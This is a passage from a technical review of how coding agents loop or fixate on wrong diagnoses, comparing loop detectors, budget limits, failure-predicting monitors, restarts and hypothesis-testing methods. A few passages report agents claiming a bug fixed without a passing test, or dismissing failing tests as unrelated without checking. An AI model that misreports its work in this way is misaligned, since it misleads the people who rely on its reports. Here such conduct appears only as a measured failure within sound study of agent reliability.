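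Small details in these rules can cause a detector to miss loops. OpenHands compares the model's written reasoning as well as its action, so it might miss an agent that rewords its reasoning before each identical command. CLFutureX, who proposed a change to the OpenHands detector, pointed out that a model can request several actions in one response, but the existing rules are written for one action and one result at a time, so they can miss loops made of larger groups.

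What a detector catches also depends on when it resets its count. OpenClaw resets the count after any different call, so an agent that alternates between two useless calls never triggers the guard. OpenRouter's detector doesn't reset a tool's count when the agent makes other calls, so it can catch that agent. But it would also count a programmer's normal cycle of editing the code and rerunning the same test.

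Software can also check a harness for missing limits before anyone runs it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches source code for paths on which an agent could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. In one project, the code kept calling the model for as long as the model kept requesting web searches. The tool reported 74 possible faults in 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 (91.9% precision). The tool can't detect whether a particular agent is making progress.

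### Similar patches and unchanged tests

Agents often make near-copies of a failed patch, which exact matching misses. A detector can instead measure how much two patches have in common. DeepEval, a testing tool for language-model applications, compares a model's successive outputs partly by their bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. If A and B are the sets of bigrams in two texts, then:

similarity = bigrams in both A and B / bigrams in A or B

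The same measure works on code, with symbols counted as words, but it can't separate trivial changes from important ones. Suppose an agent changes `round(value, places)` to `round(number, places)`, which only renames a variable. The two versions share three of seven different bigrams, so their similarity is 0.43. Now suppose it changes `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did in an earlier example. These versions share two of four bigrams, for a similarity of 0.5. The second edit changes what the program computes, yet it gets a higher similarity score than the renaming.

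Test results are a better guide to whether a debugging agent is looping than the text of its patches. A detector could record the failing tests and their error messages after each edit, and flag a loop if these stay the same for several edits. This would catch an agent that keeps renaming variables, but it would also wrongly flag one that uses each edit to rule out a different cause.

Some harnesses avoid that false alarm by ignoring reruns after a change. atomcode-core, a library for coding agents, blocks a repeated call only if the output is the same and nothing has changed the state in between. An agent that edits the code before every test run would pass this check, even if its edits were pointless.

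### A second model as reviewer

A language model can read an agent's actions in context, so it can recognise loops that don't repeat exactly. It can also misclassify methodical work as a loop. Gemini CLI uses a model-based check in addition to simpler rules, and *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) explains why that check flagged legitimate tasks such as adding a header to many files.

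The reviewing model received only the recent turns, without the user's request, so it couldn't take into account that the user wanted the same edit in every file. Its instructions also didn't tell it to compare arguments, so calls to one tool on different files looked like repetition. SandyTao520 added the request to the model's input and made the instructions clearer. The first check moved from turn 30 to turn 40, and the default interval between checks grew from three turns to ten. The change included software tests but no measurement of how many false alarms it prevented.

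Frequent checks use many tokens if the reviewer rereads the whole trajectory each time. In a run of 100 steps with 1,000 tokens per step, the reviewer would process 550,000 tokens in total if it checked every ten steps, and almost 1.7 million if it checked every three. Checking less often reduces the total but lets a loop run longer before the reviewer detects it.

At Meta, Nanda and colleagues run a reviewer called Wink alongside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it. Wink examines the trajectory at fixed intervals and inserts advice when a result is ready. In a sample of 42,807 trajectories from ordinary use, its classifier found loops in 5.21%. The researchers had required at least 80% of a classifier's alarms to be correct, so some of the reported loops may be false alarms. The figure also leaves out any loops the classifier missed.

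High precision is difficult to achieve because most runs don't contain a loop. If a share p of runs do, and a detector flags a share r of those and a share f of the others, then:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 5% of runs contain loops and a detector finds 90% of them. If it also flags 5% of healthy runs, fewer than half of its alarms are correct. For 80% of its alarms to be correct, it can flag only about 1% of healthy runs.

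After a single intervention, agents recovered from 94.29% of reasoning problems, the category that includes loops. An agent counted as recovered if it made progress and didn't show the same problem in the next 15 steps, even if it didn't complete the task. A language model judged whether agents had recovered, and some might have done so without help.

Stronger evidence comes from a 15-day experiment in which Nanda and colleagues switched Wink on for half of the live traffic. Failed tool calls, tokens per session and interventions by engineers all fell significantly. But Wink also corrects agents that ignore instructions or misuse tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from detecting loops.

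### Alarms as predictors of failure

A detector can correctly identify repetition in a run that still succeeds. Shu and colleagues checked 2,500 SWE-bench Verified runs, of which 1,815 succeeded and 685 failed. They counted ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test in between, as a search loop. They also flagged agents that read one file three times within ten actions without editing it, and agents that alternated between reading a file and making edits that failed or that they later reversed.

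The table treats each rule as a prediction that the run will fail. Recall is the share of failed runs that the rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, calculated here from the published rates.

| Rule | Successful runs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34% |
| Repeated reading | 34.0% | 44.7% | 33% |
| Back-and-forth edits | 5.0% | 8.8% | 40% |

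A search loop raises the estimated chance of failure only from 27%, the rate across all runs, to 34%. Automatically stopping runs at every search loop would also have interrupted about 750 successful runs. The signal partly reflects task difficulty, since the rule flagged 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones. It also flagged 65.0% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark, compared with 45.2% on SWE-bench Verified, so a threshold that suits one set of tasks may be too sensitive for another.

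Repeated calls with identical results can be a stronger warning, especially for capable models. In *DeLoop*'s experiments, where the harness summarised older history, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs that contained such a repeat and 12% of runs that didn't. For Qwen3-8B, which struggled with the tasks anyway, the figures were 85% and 68%.

### Gains in solved tasks

Detecting a loop doesn't necessarily help the agent finish its task. *DeLoop* compares several simple responses to looping, using Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks. The agent solved 25.1% on average with no detector, 25.3% when the harness refused repeated calls, 23.7% when it reminded a stuck agent to change course, and 21.7% when it ended the run. None of the responses clearly helped, and differences this small could be due to chance. When the harness refused repeated calls, the agent still tried to make them in 71.3% of tasks, about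 as often as when the harness allowed them.

A monitor that detects more kinds of problems has done better. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) added this monitor, LivePlan, to SWE-agent. LivePlan represents the trajectory as a graph, with a point for each distinct action and arrows for the order of the steps. A repeated action leads back to an earlier point, so LivePlan can find cycles of any length. It also flags long stretches of the same kind of work and skipped stages, such as submitting a patch without testing it.

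These rules need no language model. When one of them fires, LivePlan can prompt a stronger model for advice about the next step. The researchers compared this with giving the agent fixed advice for each rule, and with a reviewer that advised the agent every five steps whether or not a rule had fired. The results below are for the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, with the average cost per task in brackets.

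| Agent's model | No monitor | Rules with fixed advice | Reviewer every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% ($0.05) | 25.0% ($0.11) | 28.8% ($0.12) | 34.1% ($0.15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% ($0.78) | 18.9% ($0.98) | 26.1% ($0.84) | 28.4% ($1.04) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% ($0.24) | 54.2% ($0.23) | 54.5% ($0.32) | 58.0% ($0.24) |

LivePlan raised the share of solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified by 5.0 to 11.2 percentage points, but much of that gain probably comes from the stronger model's advice. With fixed advice and no second model, the gains on SWE-bench Pro were only 1.7 to 5.8 points. The results also don't separate loops from the other problems that the rules cover.

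LivePlan's advantage over the regular reviewer suggests that the timing of advice matters, though the smallest gap, 2.3 points, is only about six tasks. The regular reviewer resembles SWE-PRM, which uses a process reward model to judge the steps of a run rather than only its final result. On one task, the agent opened the buggy code at step 10, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it and told it to keep exploring. The reviewer suggested a patch after step 15, but the agent had already decided to stop, and the bug remained.

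### Fixation without repetition

Exact matching can flag an agent that is right to wait and miss one that is stuck on a wrong diagnosis. Suppose an agent checks a slow build every minute and gets the reply "still building" each time. The calls and results are identical, so the detector raises an alarm even if it hashes the results. The agent that misdiagnosed sympy-12236 kept the same hypothesis but varied its edits, so exact matching could miss it.

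Harnesses can handle waiting as a special case. In OpenClaw, tools can be marked as repeating by design, and the loop guard ignores calls to them. The guard would therefore miss an agent that kept using such a tool to check a crashed build. The exemption applies only to marked tools, so an agent that checks the build through an ordinary shell command doesn't get it.

A monitor would need to follow the agent's diagnosis as well as its actions to detect fixation. One possible sign is a series of different edits to the same function while the same test keeps failing. Checking for this would flag some fixated agents, but also agents that have found the right function and are struggling to write the fix.

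The functions an agent chooses to work on may give an early warning of failure. When Shu and colleagues compared failed and successful runs on the same task, the first difference in which functions the agents worked on typically appeared about 20 steps before the failed run ended. A live monitor has no successful run to compare against. It could compare several attempts at the same bug, but even if they all edit the same function, they may all be wrong.

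Another sign is a diagnosis that the agent has never tested. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents check their diagnosis before they continue the repair. A monitor could extract the stated cause from the agent's reasoning, then look for a later command whose result could have proved it wrong. If it found ten edits and no such command, an alarm would be justified even if every edit was different. The same approach could catch agents that dismiss a failing test as unrelated without running it on the original code, as agents usually did in *FeatureArc*.

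This remains a proposal, and a simpler check of agents' claims against evidence has had weak results. Shu and colleagues looked for runs in which the agent declared the problem fixed without a successful test after its last edit. This check flagged 9.5% of failed runs and 7.6% of successful ones.

A reviewing model could look for contradictions more directly, by listing the results that the current diagnosis doesn't explain. GPT-5 labelled this kind of failure in the cloud study by Riddell and colleagues, but its instructions included the true cause of each fault. A live monitor wouldn't have that information, so it would probably be less accurate and could push an agent away from a correct diagnosis.

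## When do limits on steps and spending help?

A budget limit stops an agent at a fixed point, so nobody has to judge whether the agent is stuck. This prevents runaway costs, but a tight limit also cuts off runs that would have succeeded. Whether a tight limit helps depends on how much a solution is worth. Monitors that try to predict failure can also save money, although they may be detecting hard tasks rather than failing runs.

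### Types of limit

Many harnesses combine limits on steps (also called turns), time and money. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, limited each agent to 100 turns, two hours and either $9 or $26, depending on the model. Each type of limit has a weakness. A step limit stops an agent that makes endless small calls, but a single step can last for hours if a test hangs. A time limit stops the hung test but penalises agents working on projects with slow tests.

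When agents have several limits, they often reach only one of them. In *CodeClash* (2025), a programming benchmark, agents could take at most 30 turns and spend at most one dollar editing code in each round. They almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models often ran out of turns. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) notes that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has no built-in limit on steps or cost, so the paper's experiment limited each turn only by time, to 40 minutes.

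An agent's bill grows faster than its step count, because the model rereads the history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 steps and 5 million over 100. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the increase. *TurnCost* (2026) found that ignoring this discount overstated costs about sevenfold when nearly all the repeated text qualified for it. The number of turns still explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of the tool outputs explained 4%. Limiting steps is therefore a fairly good way to limit spending.

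Harnesses also differ in what they do at the limit. SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist. The OpenAI Agents SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error, which the developer's code has to handle. Other harnesses grant extra turns, and a harness could also ask the user whether to continue. The choice matters when an agent has fixed the bug but is still running checks, because submitting the current patch keeps the fix, while an unhandled error may lose it.

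### Loops without a limit

A limit works only if it covers the part of the program that repeats. Suppose an agent has ten turns to write a patch, and a reviewing program makes the agent try again whenever the patch fails. The ten-turn limit applies to each attempt, but the number of attempts is unlimited.

Hou and colleagues searched for missing limits and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. Seventeen of the faults involved retries. One project, LiteRAG, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can read the reply. It ignores reading errors, so it would keep calling a model that always produced malformed plans. Another 16 faults involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved conversations between agents with no cap on turns.

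Their tool, IAL-Scan, works in five stages:

1. It translates each project into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops and limits, because agent frameworks express these in different ways.
2. It builds a graph of what can run after what and looks for cycles.
3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can reach and that repeat costly calls or keep adding to the agent's stored state, such as its message history.
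4. It checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, since the model may never produce that output.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, discards likely false alarms, and people review the rest.

The fourth stage left 340 candidates, and GPT-5.5 narrowed them to 74, which the researchers reviewed. The confirmed faults affect 0.7% of the projects searched. The true share may be higher, because the researchers found seven more faults when they checked alerts from other methods. A fault means that a loop could run without limit, whether or not it ever has.

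### When to pay for more steps

An agent should continue as long as the expected benefit of the next block of steps exceeds its cost:

p × V > c

Here p is the chance that the block solves a task that is still unsolved, V is the value of a solution, and c is the cost of the block.

*More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025) reports results for TRAE Agent, an open-source coding agent, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With no turn limit, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 75 of them at an average cost of about $0.10 per turn. The run counts in the table follow from these results, but the costs are assumptions of $0.15 per turn in the first block, $0.20 in the second and $0.25 in the last, since later turns carry a longer history. The last block also assumes 20 more turns per run.

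| Turns | Runs still going at the start | Solved in the block | Chance of success (p) | Assumed cost (c) | Break-even value (c / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 52 | 73 | 22 | 30% | $1.20 | $3.98 |
| 53 to 64 | 48 | 17 | 35% | $2.40 | $6.78 |
| 65 to the end | 25 | 12 | 48% | $5.00 | $10.42 |

If a solution is worth $8 (also an assumption), the agent should stop after turn 64. If it is worth $50, the agent should keep going, because the last block costs $5 and brings an average benefit of $24.

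Of the runs that went past turn 64, 48% succeeded, so stopping a run at that turn helps only if a 48% chance of success is worth less than the cost of continuing. Runs that ended by turn 44 succeeded more often (24 of 27, or 89%), but that rate is not relevant to the decision, because a run that has reached turn 64 can no longer be one of the quick successes.

A falling success rate doesn't show that agents are getting stuck either, because agents tend to solve the easy tasks first. Suppose half of 100 tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of success in every block, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agents solve 30% of the tasks in the first block. By the fifth block, about three easy tasks and 33 hard ones remain, and the success rate is about 13%, yet the agents are as likely to solve each remaining task as they were at the start. An agent starting fresh on one of the remaining tasks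 would probably get a hard one too.

The rule for whether to continue has to account for more than the next block. An agent may need one block to find the cause and another to write the fix, so the next block alone can look worthless even when the two together are worth paying for. The rule also has to account for the risk that an agent with a working patch could break it by continuing.

### Experiments with turn limits

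Gao and Peng also tested limits directly. They set each limit at a percentile of the number of turns the same model had used without a limit, and told the agent after every step how many turns it had left. In one version, an agent that used up its turns got a single extension. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 100, with the total cost in brackets.

| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
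|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 ($585) | 63 ($408) | 62 ($322) |
| 25th percentile | 60 ($313) | 26 ($51) | 49 ($120) |
| 50th percentile | 63 ($384) | 52 ($82) | 57 ($163) |
| 75th percentile | 71 ($447) | 65 ($129) | 57 ($198) |
| 50th, extended to the 75th if needed | 70 ($387) | 64 ($98) | 59 ($174) |

With the limit at the 75th percentile, Claude 4 Sonnet solved four fewer tasks and cost $138 less, or about $35 less per lost solution. With the extension, it solved five fewer and saved about $40 per lost solution. A team that values a fix at more than that would do better without the limit. With only 100 tasks, differences of a few solutions could easily be due to chance, including the two extra tasks that Gemini solved under the 75th-percentile limit.

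Telling the agent about the limit probably helps. Gao and Peng estimated that without reminders, Claude 4 Sonnet would have solved 63 tasks at the 75th percentile instead of 71. The estimate may exaggerate the benefit because it counts every interrupted run as a failure, even if a working patch was already in the files. The tests with OpenCode also included mini-SWE-agent, a small harness that gives the model only a command line. Without a running count of the commands used, agents in that harness tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

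Gao and Peng suggest that mild time pressure also keeps agents focused. Their example is sympy-22456, in which SymPy failed to rebuild one of its own text objects. With no limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro found an empty list of arguments but never investigated why it was empty. It rewrote the same method repeatedly, introduced new errors and submitted a wrong patch after 82 turns. With a limit and reminders, it found the cause and fixed the bug in 35 turns. The second run ended before it reached the limit, so the cutoff does not explain its success. The reminders may have helped, but two runs of the same model can also differ by chance.

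How much a higher limit helps depends on the task and the model. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a 60-turn limit cut off 112 runs by Kimi K3 on five bugs. When the researchers reran them with 120 turns, 108 completed successfully. In *DatalogBench* (2026), where models write database queries, raising the limit from four turns to eight added 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and nothing for Claude Opus 5, because few sessions needed the extra turns. *SWE-CI* (2026) reports that weaker models tended to use all 20 of their turns without finishing the task.

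### Stopping after the tests pass

Some of the waste comes after the agent has finished the repair. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs and tested the patch at intermediate steps with the benchmark's hidden tests. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and these commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of those runs, it then submitted the patch it already had.

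One study tested a rule that ends a run once the agent's tests have passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 22.8% and the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point, though the data could not rule out a loss of more than two points. In SWE-agent, where the model more often changed its patch after the stopping point, the loss was 2.8 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rule slightly increased the number of solved tasks, because the model's edits after that point broke more patches than they repaired.

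Asking the agent to decide when to submit worked poorly. When asked after its first passing test whether to submit, Qwen3.6-27B answered yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. *EET* (2026) instead gives the agent records of similar past issues to help it estimate whether its patch is good enough.

Stopping runs with perfect knowledge of the hidden tests could have saved 73% to 90% of the cost. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, nearly half of that saving would come from abandoning runs that never succeed, which requires predicting which runs will fail.

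### Predicting failure early

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small language model to estimate from the bug report and recent steps whether a run would fail. They used a separate monitor partly because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own budgets. When set so that it wrongly stopped about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. Stopping runs based only on their step count saved 10% to 12%. For Qwen3.6-27B, which solved about two-thirds of its tasks, wrongly stopping 5% of successful runs means losing roughly three solved tasks per 100 attempted.

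A monitor also has to pay for itself. Liang and colleagues, who tested one called StopLoss, express the change in cost per solved task as:

cost with monitor / cost without = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

A monitor that stops runs it expects to fail lowers the cost per solved task only if g > m + r, where g is the share of running costs it saves, m is its own cost as a share of the original running costs, and r is the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. Of the monitors tested, Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and stopping the runs it flagged saved 16.0% of running costs. But its checks cost 44.9% of the original running costs and it stopped 4.3% of the successful runs, so each solved task cost 35% more.

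StopLoss uses much smaller models. With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% and stopped about three of the 306 runs that would have succeeded. On tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, it lowered that cost by 24.2% but stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. A team that values solutions highly would lose more from those 40 failures than it would save.

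These monitors may be detecting hard tasks instead of failing attempts. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 runs, with several attempts at many of the tasks. It tested whether monitors could distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, using the first 20,000 tokens of each. The monitors did no better than chance, including one adapted from the design by Wang and colleagues. If a monitor detects only difficulty, a harness could filter out or reassign hard tasks before the run begins and save those 20,000 tokens.

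The result applies to early predictions. In one of the four settings, a simple monitor did slightly better than chance by 40,000 tokens, but by then the agent had used much of its budget. Wang and colleagues also found that their monitor caught fewer failures without the agent's recent steps, so it used more than the bug report. Those steps may still have indicated mainly that the task was hard.

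Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated stopping an agent at 20,000 tokens and starting again from scratch within the same total budget. In 216 of 224 comparisons, letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks or used fewer tokens, and did no worse on the other measure. A new attempt has less budget left and must explore the code again. Keeping the old edits can help. When Wang and colleagues used a more sensitive alarm, restarting Qwen3.6-27B with its old edits available raised its solve rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%. Restarting with the old edits also used 43.8% more tokens than a single ordinary run.

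When a model reaches its time limit, the system can instead pass the task to a stronger model. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated this with recorded runs of GLM-4.7-Flash and the larger GLM-4.7. Trying the small model first reduced computing costs by 16.4% without lowering the solve rate, but the average time per task doubled from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes. The longest time limit, two hours, saved the most, so the savings did not come from stopping the small model early. The simulation also sent the task to the larger model whenever the small model's patch failed the task's tests, and a team fixing a new bug may not have tests that reliable.

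### Limits and wrong diagnoses

A budget limit caps how much an agent can spend on a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't correct the diagnosis. In sympy-22456, a limit of 45 turns would have ended the unrestricted run about halfway through, with the bug still unfixed. If the harness then submitted the current patch, that patch would reflect the wrong diagnosis. More turns help an agent that is still learning from its failures, but one that never questions its diagnosis will use them to pursue the same idea. An agent that quickly patches the wrong file and submits will never reach the limit.

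## What gets an agent off a wrong hypothesis?

No method has reliably got debugging agents off a wrong hypothesis. A fresh start helps only if the next attempt is likely to go differently, and leaving the old edits in place can cancel the benefit. Agents given a reviewer or a list of rival hypotheses have improved more, but in those experiments they usually also had more compute or a second attempt.

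The methods differ in what they change:

| Method | What it changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | Removes the old reasoning and edits | The agent loses what it learned and may repeat the mistake |
| Return to a checkpoint | Removes the work after a chosen point | The mistake may lie before that point |
| Trimmed context | Removes old text | The record of failed fixes may go too |
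| Rival hypotheses with tests | Changes what the agent looks for | The real cause may be missing from the list |
| Reviewer | Adds a second judgement | Bad advice may disrupt a good run |
| Parallel runs | Add variety | All the runs may share one mistake |

### When a fresh start pays

A fresh start gives up the current attempt's chance of success in exchange for a new attempt's chance. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give a formula for the change in success rate when a monitor decides which runs to restart:

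gain = (1 − q) × τ × p − q × φ × (1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the current attempt would succeed if it continued, and p is the chance that a new attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor restarts a share τ of the runs that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. Suppose half of all runs would succeed without a restart, and the monitor restarts 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. If a new attempt has no chance of success, restarting lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. If a new attempt has an 80% chance, restarting raises the success rate by 35 points, although the monitor is equally accurate in both cases.

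If an agent will never drop its wrong diagnosis, q is zero, so a restart can't reduce its chance of success. The benefit then depends on p, which depends on why the agent went wrong. An agent that happened to open the wrong file first may open a better one next time. GPT-5.5's inconsistent results on DistDebug-Bench suggest that luck has some effect. But if a misleading bug report caused the mistake, the new attempt starts from the same report and may go wrong in the same way.

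Attempts at the same task usually end the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.71 to 0.82 across four combinations of model and harness. The correlation is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if attempts at the same task always have the same outcome.

Restarting also uses up budget. One of the restart simulations described earlier gave agents using Qwen3.5 in the SWE-agent harness 75,000 tokens per task. They solved 28.7% of tasks when every run continued, and 20.7% when a monitor restarted the half of the runs it rated less promising. That monitor couldn't tell good attempts from bad, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if a harness restarted only agents with a wrong diagnosis.

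The best time to restart also varies between models. Jain and Vedam used recorded runs on seven SymPy issues to estimate the effect of restarting after 16 model calls, with a total budget of 30. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but the effect disappeared when they added 12 more issues. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often found its solution after call 16, restarting at the same point lowered the success rate by 42.3 percentage points.

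### Old edits in a fresh context

Clearing the conversation is not a full restart if the agent's edits stay in the code. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a repository containing changes that another agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. The new agent saw the original request and the changed code, but not the earlier reasoning or any warning that the attempt had failed. The researchers compared its results with runs by the same model on the same tasks, starting from clean code. The table shows the results on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks.

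| Model | Solved from clean code | Solved from failed work | Failed runs from failed work that ended with the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |

The inherited code was often nearly finished, with the median version passing 98.4% of the hidden tests. Each model could pass most of the tests that the inherited code failed when it started from clean code (73% to 88%), but it passed only 14% to 48% of them when it started from the inherited code.

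Li and colleagues call the pattern "acceptance bias", because the agents relied on the existing work to decide what was left to do. Every agent inspected the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started over. Agents also tended to miss the files that the earlier agent had wrongly ignored, changing them in only 7% to 15% of runs from the failed work, compared with 41% to 48% of runs from clean code. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the inherited changes, ran the package's tests, saw them pass and submitted without changing a file. Eleven hidden tests still failed, though the same model had passed all of them when it started from clean code.

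GPT-6 Sol was better at identifying the defect. In 11 of the 30 failed runs the researchers sampled, it found the defect and tried to repair it, but the repair was inadequate.

Edits from an interrupted attempt can be useful if the agent treats them as optional. Wang and colleagues started each new attempt from a clean copy of the code and provided the earlier edits as a patch the agent could inspect, apply or remove. The instructions described the patch as an unverified lead. The researchers avoided written summaries of the old attempt because these had drawn new agents back to the earlier reasoning.

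Qwen3.6-27B solved about five percentage points more tasks when it restarted with its old edits than when it restarted without them. About three of those points came from preserving good work in runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake. Only 8.8% of these runs failed after a restart with the edits, compared with 27.5% without them. The other two points or so came from correcting runs that would have failed. Restarting rescued 28.9% of those with the edits and 20.2% without them.

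Jain and Vedam tried three ways of reusing agents' earlier work, and none solved a task. In the first, when an agent gave three malformed responses in a row, their harness cleared the conversation, kept the code and supplied a short summary of the changed files. None of 20 such runs solved the task, compared with one of 20 ordinary runs. They also combined failed patches in 19 ways and gave four fresh agents sets of patches labelled as failed, but none of these produced a solution. These are small tests on a few hard issues. Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and an agent that produces malformed responses may not have a wrong diagnosis.

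### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that the harness can restore. It may contain only the code, or the conversation as well. Restoring the code can recover a good fix that the agent later overwrote, but it leaves a wrong diagnosis in the context. To remove the diagnosis, the harness has to restore the conversation from before the agent adopted it, and someone has to work out when that was.

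Kim and colleagues propose saving an edit once it passes the project's existing tests, so that later edits can't destroy it. This could have saved the five overwritten correct patches described earlier, and perhaps the 25 near-identical ones. They did not test this in live runs, where a harness would also save wrong patches that pass the existing tests.

There is little evidence that going back a few steps helps in general. In preliminary tests by Wang and colleagues, an existing method that reverses some of an agent's steps slightly lowered the solve rate, probably because it disrupted successful runs.

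### Trimming the context

A harness can also remove some of a run's history and let the run continue. Xia and colleagues compared several ways to do this on web research questions. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks for some of these methods.

| Context | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summary once the history gets long | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Tool results from only the last three rounds | 60.1% | 59.9% |
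| Last three rounds, plus summaries | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Separate sub-agents that report back only their conclusions | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Telling an agent to keep searching had almost no effect while its history stayed in the context. On the hardest benchmark, GLM-4.7 gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer in 58.2% of runs without a prompt from the harness to continue, and in 57.8% with one. This suggests that unsuccessful work in the context can make an agent stop searching even when it is told to continue.

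These agents mostly gave up too early, which is almost the opposite of fixation. Trimming might still help a fixated agent by removing the repeated statements of its diagnosis. But it may also remove the evidence against that diagnosis, and Mittal's agents declined faster when compression removed their earlier work. One compromise would be to keep a list of failed fixes and their test results but drop the reasoning behind them, so the agent could see what it had tried without rereading the argument for its old diagnosis. No experiment covered here has tested such a list on debugging agents.

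### Rival hypotheses

An agent with two or more hypotheses can look for a result that tells them apart. In ZooKeeper-3769, for example, an agent that listed both a failed connection and a stopped receiving thread would have had a reason to check the thread and would have found the crash in the log.

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes a diagnostic system built around this idea. Marozzo and Liò tested it on 100 mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults from online forums, not on software. A language model played the user and answered the system's questions based on the original posts, without seeing the reported solution.

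The system has three roles, all played by the same model:

- One interviews the user and proposes a diagnosis.
- One keeps a list of possible causes and updates it after each answer.
- One looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause, then asks about it.

In one example, a water pump sometimes fails to start. The cause could be a faulty pressure switch or a worn starting capacitor, so the system asks whether the motor hums during a failed start. A hum suggests that the motor has power, which makes a faulty switch less likely. It doesn't prove that the capacitor is at fault, because a mechanical obstruction could also make the motor hum.

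After each informative answer, the system updates the weight w of each hypothesis i:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × φᵢ / Σ (wⱼ × φⱼ)

The factor φ (unrelated to the φ in the restart formula) is larger for hypotheses that fit the answer better, but no factor can be more than twice another. Suppose three causes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an answer favours the second cause as strongly as the system allows. The weights become about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. The second cause now leads, but the others remain possible. This caution suits a user's recollections, but a program can sometimes give a decisive answer, for instance by showing that a suspected function never ran.

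The researchers scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the reported cause. They also recorded the score of the best hypothesis each method had considered.

| Method | Questions asked | Hypotheses considered | Best hypothesis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 4.3 | 81.2 | 67.3 |
| Up to five questions | 5.0 | 4.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 2.5 | 21.0 | 84.0 | 61.5 |
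| Investigator | 5.2 | 9.0 | 89.2 | 79.2 |

Tree of Thoughts develops several lines of reasoning and discards the weaker ones. It produced the most hypotheses but the worst final diagnoses, so generating many hypotheses is not enough. Even the investigator system often considered a better explanation than the one it chose.

The investigator scored 6.9 points higher than the five-question method while asking about as many questions. However, it made many more model calls per question, so the comparison doesn't control for compute. The search for contrary observations seems to matter more than the weight updates. Removing the search lowered the final score from 79.2 to 74.0, while removing the weight updates lowered it only to 78.5.

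Marozzo and Liò also tested misleading suggestions from the user. In ten cases, they added a sentence in which the user blamed a plausible but wrong cause. The system had instructions to treat a user's theory as a hypothesis to investigate, not as evidence. Its average score fell from 80 to 76, and it chose the suggested cause in two cases. They did not give the same suggestions to the simpler methods, so the test doesn't show whether the hypothesis list made the system more resistant to them.

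Debugging agents might benefit more from this approach, since they can run tests instead of relying on a user's memory. But Xiao and Yu's instruction to seek contrary evidence had mixed results, which suggests that the extra structure may not suit every model.

### The Expert-Executor experiment

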